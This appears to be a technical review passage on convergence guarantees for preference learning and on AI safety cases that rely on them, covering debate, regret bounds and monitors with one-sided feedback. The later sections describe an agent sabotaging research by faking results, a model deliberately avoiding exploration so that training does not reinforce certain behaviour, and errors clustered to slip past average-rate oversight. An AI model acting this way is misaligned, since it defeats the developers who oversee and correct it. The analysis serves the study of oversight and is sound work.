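*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence guarantee for DPO run in rounds, where each round uses comparisons of the current policy's answers. If the first batch is large enough, it moves the policy closer to the target. The policy's answers then cover the target better, which makes the next batch more informative. As this repeats, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

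Let $C$ now be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within a distance $R$ of it, a region that includes the starting policy. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the numbers of comparisons are, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\text{fixed data: } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2},\qquad \text{fresh data: } \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\Big\}.$$

With $C$ = 1 million, $R$ = 10 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, that is 10 billion comparisons rather than about 7 million. The formula for fixed data is a lower bound for the worst case, so no better method of analysing the original comparisons would reduce the number needed in that case.

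The learner does not deliberately explore, so the guarantee assumes that the starting model already gives good answers often enough for a batch of about $C$ comparisons to contain some information about them. In the worst case, $C$ grows exponentially with $R$, and even the first batch is too large to collect. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of the answers from a fixed distribution that covers all features evenly. This removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds, but people would have to judge many answers that the model would rarely give.

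Both versions assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy that is linear in known features, and labels that follow the true preferences. If the labels come from a biased judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences just as fast.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, explain why a learner can manage without added exploration. With scores between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its reference probability. The learner can therefore still give any answer that the reference model can give, which provides a kind of exploration. Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds if the true preferences belong to a known class. However, the bound also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$ and $5\times10^{21}$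 for $\beta=0.02$. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, report that $\beta$ values of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, though its rewards were on a different scale.

Deliberate exploration can even backfire. Li and Yan study an existing method that favours answers whose advantage over a baseline is uncertain. In their example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have 0. If the good answer doesn't come up in the first round, the method favours the two bad ones and has people compare them with each other. These comparisons don't show how either compares with the good answer, so the method keeps favouring the bad ones. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from optimal for 11,000 rounds.

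They address this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, with no exponential factors. The proof assumes that the reference model does not favour clearly worse answers too strongly, and it covers only a single prompt. A bound on total regret also does not establish how good the final policy is, as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and developers usually release the final policy.

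### Accurate scores that teach slowly

The problems so far involve convergence to the wrong target, but learning can also be extremely slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The speed depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among answers that the current policy is likely to give.

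Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and the better one scores 1 and the other 0. Policy-gradient training shifts probability towards the better answer at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)\times(\text{difference in scores}),$$

where $p$ is its current probability. Now suppose a safety-minded grader reserves most of the scale for rare disasters and gives the two answers 0.91 and 0.90. The ranking is the same, but without a KL penalty learning takes 100 times as long. With a penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the target changes as well, because the best policy gives the better answer only 52.5% of the time.

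For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for one language model and barely improve another.

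They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a high-quality reward model standing in for human preferences. One reward model, trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers, ranked 66% of such pairs correctly and had a variance of 0.63. Another ranked all pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.11, because the researchers had deliberately reduced the spread of its scores. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly. Across the handful of reward models tested, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

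Accuracy still matters, because in longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell, as in the emoji example. Accuracy is also sufficient if the model doesn't learn from the scores but generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score.

### When the judgements disagree

All these guarantees assume that the labels reflect one fixed set of preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how the usual method treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, although it could also reflect changes in the raters' state. Suppose tired raters prefer shorter answers, and difficult prompts tend to reach them late in the day. The reward model would then learn to favor short answers to difficult prompts. This is the same confounding problem as in the icy warehouse. Detecting it requires records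 of who judged what and when, which the paper notes are often missing.

Preferences also change over time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give older comparisons exponentially less weight. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A for 20 weeks, and then 80% prefer B for the next 20. Weighting all the weeks equally gives an estimate of 50% for B, or no preference. Reducing the weight by 5% per week of age raises the estimate to 64%. Reducing it by 20% raises the estimate to 79%, but that estimate rests mostly on the last few weeks of data. Son and colleagues prove a regret bound that depends on an upper limit on the total drift. Their method clearly beat standard DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't, but the drift was simulated, partly by switching between reward models. If the chatbot itself changes what people like, the drift is performative,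 and a limit set in advance may not hold.

When people's preferences are inconsistent, what the reward model converges to can depend on which pairs they judge, however many labels they provide. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent these preferences. If people judge all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. If they judge only A against B and B against C, the fit predicts that 84% would prefer A to C, although 70% prefer C.

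*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is one of several papers that replace scores with a search for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Many such methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all policies from training, which is impractical to use with large language models, so EGPO is designed to guarantee convergence for the last policy. Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound also holds when preferences are inconsistent.

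Cleaning the data can also introduce bias. Suppose two people judge each pair independently, and developers discard the pairs on which they disagree. If 70% of people prefer A, both judges choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so A wins 84% of the remaining comparisons. Discarding the disagreements squares the odds, which doubles the gap between the scores. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. In the chatbot example, halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the share of harmful emoji answers from 1.6% to 71%.

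### Relabelling and staying close

In practice, developers limit how far the policy drifts, collect new comparisons of its latest answers, and repeat. They hope each round corrects the errors in the learned reward that the policy exploited in the previous round, before those errors do much damage.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF. They trained a language model of 410 million parameters against smaller reward models, and used a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of people to supply the labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The reward models became harder to exploit with each round, and the policies scored higher with the labelling model. The gains levelled off after three rounds for most methods, and every method still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after four.

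Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, such as using only those from the latest round. A plausible reason is the kind of forgetting Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong. Once the chatbot stops giving emoji answers, they disappear from the latest data, and a reward model trained only on those data may score them too highly again. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was also robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

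This is good evidence that relabelling reduces the coverage problem. It is weaker evidence about human judgement, because the labels came from a model with fixed, consistent preferences and no fatigue. If an answer is bad but persuasive, people will keep preferring it, and each new round of labels will confirm the error. A KL penalty doesn't solve this either. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that the penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not repair a reward that is out of date or open to exploitation.

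Developers can also look for rare failures before optimisation reaches them, but only if they think of what to test. In the chatbot example, 100 comparisons that pair emoji answers with refusals would expose the wrong score, while a random sample would need about 500,000 comparisons to include 100 emoji answers.

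## Safety arguments that assume training converges

If developers keep collecting new judgements and retraining, a mistake lasts only until the next update. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this idea to argue that a continually retrained system can do only limited total damage when no single decision matters much. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) included that argument in a longer one, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Both arguments use guarantees from learning theory that depend on assumptions about data.

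### Low stakes and frequent retraining

A setting is low-stakes in Christiano's sense if people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves exactly as its developers want from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one output can make to $U_t$, and let $k$ be the delay, meaning the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the current one. The goal is to lose at most an amount of order

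$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that always behaves as its developers want.

The argument starts by splitting the total loss into single decisions. Write $y_t$ for the actual output and $y^*_t$ for the one that the well-behaved system would give. Then $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$, because both sides describe a system that did what it actually did up to step $t$ and behaves well afterwards. The intermediate terms therefore cancel:

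$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

Each term on the right is at most $\rho$, and developers can train the system to reduce it. The system doesn't have to handle unfamiliar situations well at first, because developers soon retrain it on them and the damage in the meantime is small.

The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from online learning, the study of learners that alternate between making decisions and updating on the results. If the loss is a convex function of the weights (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), gradient descent's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most order $\sqrt{T}$. This holds for any sequence of inputs.

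With $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, and ignoring constants, the average loss over $T$ decisions is at most $100/\sqrt{T}$. This bound is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. For the first 10,000 decisions it is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing, because the loss on any decision is at most 1 anyway.

(With convex losses, the delay can do less harm than this. Developers could run 100 learners in rotation, so that each has its feedback by its next turn. Each makes $T/k$ decisions, and the total loss is of order $k\sqrt{T/k} = \sqrt{kT}$, or 0.01 per decision after a million. Nobody is likely to train 100 large language models in rotation, though.)

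Christiano claims a proof only for convex losses and a fixed target. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is a conjecture for them. The argument for it is that getting stuck during gradient descent should hold back well-behaved and badly behaved systems about equally, and that the fair comparison is with the best system training can find. Christiano also considered the experiments known at the time broadly consistent with such a bound. The target isn't quite fixed either, because the well-behaved system used for comparison has to be as capable as the current one, which keeps changing. Christiano expects similar methods to cover this case. In the theorems on changing tasks, however, the bounds depended on how far the target moved.

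The bound also limits only the total loss, not when the loss occurs. A system that has made a million decisions without any loss could fail completely on the next 105,000 and still satisfy the bound, because $100\sqrt{1{,}105{,}000}$ is about 105,000. A good record during training therefore does not guarantee good behaviour soon afterwards. And if developers stop retraining because human feedback has become too slow or expensive, the bound no longer applies.

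For a robot at the edge of a cliff, one decision can lose all the reward from the remaining steps, so $\rho$ is about $T$ and the bound exceeds the total reward that could be lost. Such cases need methods in which the agent asks for help. Christiano acknowledges that serious harm is possible even when stakes are low. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of tiny steps, a system could steadily make things worse through steps that people couldn't understand. The argument depends on the reward accounting for each small harm.

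### An argument built on debate

Human judges may be unable to provide such a reward if the system knows more than they do. Buhl and colleagues therefore use debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and training rewards them according to which one wins. In the version they consider, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns a probability to each one.

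Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back a paper, and then has its data centre reset. The safety case makes four claims:

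1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In such an equilibrium, at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of the system's answers are wrong.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the share of errors below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

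**Reaching equilibrium.** The claim about convergence has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues would first prove that a suitable pair of debaters exists, then check that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. But the warehouse robot that never went outside would also have passed those checks, because its estimates settled at a stable, sensible-looking 6. They must still show that training hasn't merely settled on a policy that no small change can improve. For this, they cite the fact that some games small enough to fit in a table are quick to solve, but acknowledge that debate between language models isn't such a game. They have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck.

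The sketch also requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on high rewards by leaving strategies untried. A model might deliberately avoid exploring to keep training from reinforcing certain behaviour. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain such guarantees and call this a major gap.

**Few errors at equilibrium.** To support this claim, the paper compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows up every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each line. This procedure would be impossible to run in practice. The claim holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure and those answers are mostly true. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. According to the paper, good human input will probably be among the hardest parts to secure.

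In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give the resulting bound on total loss:

$$O\big(\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'\,T\big).$$

The second term grows in proportion to $T$. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon' = 1\%$, the average loss after a hundred million decisions is 0.01 from slow learning plus 0.01 from errors that remain at equilibrium. More training shrinks only the first part, so even if everything works, training converges to a policy that is wrong up to 1% of the time.

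**Few errors during deployment.** In the sketch, debate evaluates every answer and action, with retraining every $k$ steps. Buhl and colleagues regard this part of the argument as straightforward if the training is set up correctly. It avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs for the same reason as Christiano's argument. But the theorem behind the $\sqrt{T}$ covers one learner with convex losses, not two neural networks that learn by competing with each other. Many convergence results for such games, as in the search for Nash equilibria in RLHF, cover only the average of the training policies.

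A limit on an agent's average error rate doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a run. Suppose sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions in one run, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them bad. If the errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a run is about one in five million. If the agent instead behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and takes only bad actions in the other, the error rate is still 1%, but the chance of sabotage is one in a hundred. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, and they worry about coordination between runs, but this example needs only one run. Retraining during the run might prevent the sabotage if it works within a few hundred steps, but the regret bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

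### What the debate argument assumes about data

Buhl and colleagues state many of their assumptions openly. They require exploration guarantees, good human input, and a debate game that nobody can win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. They also assume that small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer, that every output is evaluated, and that people follow the protocol. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

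Other conditions on how the data come about remain implicit:

- **Rejected work stays in the training data.** A paper leaves the data centre only if a checker accepts it in every one of several debates. If developers also removed rejected papers from training, the agent would learn only from papers that had passed. This would be the same selection bias as when engineers delete episodes that a supervisor stopped.
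- **The people's judgements cover the debates that actually occur.** Evaluating every output is feasible because a model imitates human judges, and people supply only some of the judgements that it learns from. The sketch requires the imitation to be accurate but leaves open how to choose the cases for people to judge.
- **The log shows whose action it was.** If a monitor replaces or stops an action, training must not credit the agent's intended action with the result. This is the issue from safe interruptibility, where the choice of log determined what Q-learning converged to.

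The first and last conditions require little more than storage and careful bookkeeping. The coverage condition requires human time, so it matters how much of the guarantee still holds when people judge only part of the output.

### Judging a random sample

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied this problem for a learner with limited feedback. The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives the theorem and its proof. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner chooses among $N$ options with losses between 0 and 1. It can make about $m$ checks in total, each of which reveals how well every option would have done in that round.

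The learner decides whether to check by flipping a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $\epsilon = m/n$. After a check, it divides each observed loss by $\epsilon$, and without one it records a loss of zero. As with the reweighting of deleted runs, this makes the recorded losses right on average. The learner picks options at random, with probabilities that shrink exponentially as an option's recorded loss grows. For a learning rate $\eta$, the proof bounds the regret by

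$$\frac{\eta\,n}{2\epsilon} + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

The first term reflects the noise from dividing by $\epsilon$, and the second reflects the time needed to single out the best of $N$ options. The best choice of $\eta$ makes the two equal, which gives a regret of at most

$$n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

With 10 options and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 2,100 if the learner checks every round and about 21,000 if it checks 1% of them. In general, checking a share $q$ of the rounds multiplies the bound by $1/\sqrt{q}$. The textbook also proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The average regret per round depends only on the number of checks, not on how many rounds go unchecked.

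If the same factor applied to Christiano's bound, with $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, the average loss per decision would be:

| Decisions | People judge every output | People judge a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Sampling preserves the guarantee but delays it by a factor of 100. The real delay may be longer, because the theorem assumes that each check reveals how good the alternatives would have been, and grading one answer doesn't reveal that.

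If one of the options never errs, the total regret is much smaller, but checking only a sample of rounds raises the bound by a larger factor. The bound is then of order $n\ln(Nn)/m$. Leaving out constants, this is about 16 if the learner checks all million rounds and 1,600, or 100 times as much, if it checks 1% of them.

In principle, the share of rounds that are checked can shrink to zero. The textbook shows that average regret still vanishes in the limit if the number of checks grows faster than $\log n \cdot \log\log n$, which is only about 86 after a million rounds (with logarithms to base 2). But with 86 checks and 10 options, the bound on average regret is 0.23, so a supervisor who relied on this result would have to wait a very long time for a useful guarantee.

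The checks have to be random. With a fixed schedule, such as every hundredth output, the unchecked outputs could differ from the checked ones in any way without the learner detecting it. The theorem allows outcomes to depend on the learner's past choices and past checks, which makes it more robust in this respect than the performance bounds for changing tasks, which assume that the changes don't depend on the learner. But regret compares the options only on the outcomes that occurred, so it doesn't count harm the learner does by influencing later outcomes.

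### Checking what looks suspicious

Human supervisors usually check the answers that look wrong. Suppose a chatbot can answer in a plain style or a polished one. Plain answers are wrong 10% of the time, and half of the wrong ones look suspicious. Polished answers are wrong 20% of the time but never look suspicious. If people check only suspicious answers and training treats the rest as correct, plain answers appear to be wrong 5% of the time and polished answers appear to be always right. Training then converges to the polished style. The chatbot makes, on average, one more mistake in every ten answers than it would in the plain style, and this gap never shrinks, so regret grows in proportion to $T$.

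A small random sample fixes this. Suppose people check all suspicious answers, and a program sends them a random 1% of the others, each of which counts for 100. The recorded error rates then average 10% and 20%, as they should. The proof for random checks still works when the probability of a check varies, as long as a program sets it, records it and keeps it at or above a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 1%, the bound is at most ten times as large as with full checking.

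A program can also concentrate the checks where they help most. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven) gives algorithms that forecast a yes-or-no sequence by combining experts' advice and select the rounds in which to ask for the true answer. They need far fewer answers than standard methods, but still ask often enough to achieve the best possible regret in the worst case. That guarantee depends on the algorithms' selection rule, so it doesn't carry over to a supervisor who chooses what to check by hunch.

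### Feedback after only one kind of decision

A monitor that decides which outputs people should inspect has a related problem. It gets feedback only on the outputs it flags, because nobody checks the ones it lets pass. Theorists call this apple tasting, after a taster who tastes or discards each apple and learns whether it is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction for good emails that it hides from the user.

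Suppose outputs come in endless variety and exactly one kind is harmful. A monitor that always found out whether each output was harmful could let everything pass by default and make only one mistake, because it would recognise the harmful kind from then on. With one-sided feedback, the same monitor would let the harmful kind pass forever.

Random inspections solve this too. If the monitor flags a random share $p$ of the outputs that look fine, it causes about $pT$ unnecessary inspections over $T$ outputs and misses the harmful kind about $1/p$ times before catching it. The sum of the two is smallest, at $2\sqrt{T}$, when $p = 1/\sqrt{T}$. Over a million outputs, the monitor would flag one in a thousand, causing about 1,000 unnecessary inspections and 1,000 misses. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, the best share is 1%, with about 10,000 unnecessary inspections and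 100 misses.

Raman and colleagues describe a general version of this result, which Helmbold and colleagues proved in 2000. If a learner with full feedback makes at most $M_+$ false alarms and $M_-$ misses, a randomised learner with one-sided feedback can keep its expected number of mistakes to

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T\,M_-}.$$

With 10 of each and a million outputs, the limit rises from 20 mistakes to about 6,300. That is still only 0.6% of all outputs, and the share keeps falling as the number of outputs grows.

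Raman and colleagues also prove that if the truth follows some rule in a known class, without noise, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow in only three ways: it stays constant, grows as $\sqrt{T}$, or grows as $T$. It stays constant for any finite class. With a fixed list of 1,000 kinds of output, the monitor can flag each kind once and then knows them all. If there are endlessly many kinds and exactly one is harmful, the number grows as $\sqrt{T}$. But if exactly one is harmless, the monitor can flag everything until it finds the harmless one, and makes just one mistake. A monitor that flags by default therefore gets the information it needs to correct itself, while one that lets outputs pass by default has to flag some just to get that information.

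With noisy labels, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ for any class learnable with full feedback. If the class has a Littlestone dimension of 10, the worst-case regret over a million outputs is between about 1,100 and 35,000 mistakes, according to Raman and colleagues' bounds.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner can learn every class that is learnable in the easiest standard setting without using randomness, which was previously unknown. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses the order in which it goes through a finite set of cases, as an auditor might with a batch of logged outputs. These theorems apply to learners that follow a specified algorithm, so they do not cover a supervisor who relies on hunches.

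*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses apple tasting to save an expert's time. A rule of thumb suggests each action, and a classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree. The learner asks the expert whenever the classifier predicts disagreement. It also asks about a random sample of the cases where the classifier predicts agreement, because otherwise the classifier would never discover the disagreements it missed. The method counts errors separately for each suggested action, since some are much more common than others, and asks more often when the imbalance is large. Developers could use the same technique for a monitor that chooses which of an AI system's outputs to send to people.

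### Whether the theorems matter in practice

Some alignment researchers think it matters little if human oversight breaks the assumptions of convergence theorems, because nobody relies on these theorems when training large systems and they never applied to such training anyway. A robot that tried to meet the exploration condition of the classic theorems would soon destroy itself. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could produce about $10^{4699}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and it will only ever try a tiny fraction of them. The algorithms that developers use also include approximations that invalidate the proofs.

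Other researchers reply that the theorems describe an ideal that real algorithms come close to. They argue that nobody would use reinforcement learning if agents didn't usually end up doing what earned reward. Sceptics accept that observation but say the evidence for it is experimental. They also dispute the further conclusion that training produces an agent that tries to maximise reward, since many internal mechanisms could lead to the same behaviour.

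The sceptics are right that a system can work even when no convergence theorem applies to it. Deep Q-networks learned to play Atari games without a convergence proof, and robots learned to fold towels with human help that no theorem covers. But the sceptics' objection also counts against any safety argument that relies on convergence. Buhl and colleagues describe their safety case sketch as the first whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. If the theory doesn't apply to real training, the sketch loses that evidence.

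The objection also affects some theorems more than others. Christiano's bound doesn't require infinite exploration or a visit to every state, because it compares two systems only on the inputs that arise. But it requires some random variation in the outputs, so that developers can estimate what a different output would have led to. In practice, the open questions about this bound are whether it holds for neural networks and whether the reward is right.

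Oversight introduces the same errors whether or not anyone uses a theorem. If the training signal never reflects the mistakes in polished answers, a neural network will favour polished answers just as a tabular method would. The theorems are useful for identifying which property the data lacks. Experiments can identify it too, but only if researchers have data on outputs that the supervisor normally wouldn't check.

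### What safety cases claim in 2026

The safety guidance and criticism that appeared in 2026 mostly deal with tests, monitoring and procedures rather than convergence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's article in the Chinese business press, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines say that developers should repair faulty training environments, secure the sandboxes, and monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A separate team member writes a report on weaknesses in the safety case, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run.

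None of these measures depends on training having converged, so the failure of a convergence theorem wouldn't undermine them. But some of them do change the data. Repairing an environment during training changes the task, and pausing after alerts makes the timing of the data depend on what the model did. Another measure requires developers to keep tamper-proof records of all agent interactions in training, evaluation and internal use, which would let an analyst see which runs never reached the training data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise combines several layers of protection, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after release.

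Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) comes closest to a claim about training. It lists four claims that developers must be able to make about attempts by a model to subvert its developers' control:

- training did not incentivise subversion;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
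- monitors would detect reasoning about it.

The claim about incentives is weaker than a convergence claim because it concerns what training rewarded, not where training ended up. But it still depends on how developers handled the data. In the earlier coding example, dropping the flagged runs left the model with a reward for cheating. A developer who looked only at the remaining runs couldn't tell how often the monitor had intervened. To support the claim, the developer would need to know which runs were filtered out and why.

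In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the field pays too little attention to training. They say that safety cases for advanced AI mostly try to show that a finished model is safe because tests found no serious problem. In aviation, by contrast, engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. By that standard, a safety case should also explain how developers chose the training data and how human intervention affected them. They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, since decisions at one stage affect the others.

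Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, agrees that safety assurance should start at the beginning of development, but argues that its methods soon run into unsolved scientific questions when engineers apply them to advanced AI. One of the first steps is to draw a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks the designer is responsible for never get addressed. For a system that learns under supervision, this suggests including the supervisors and the rules for what they check, override and delete, because those rules help determine what the system learns.
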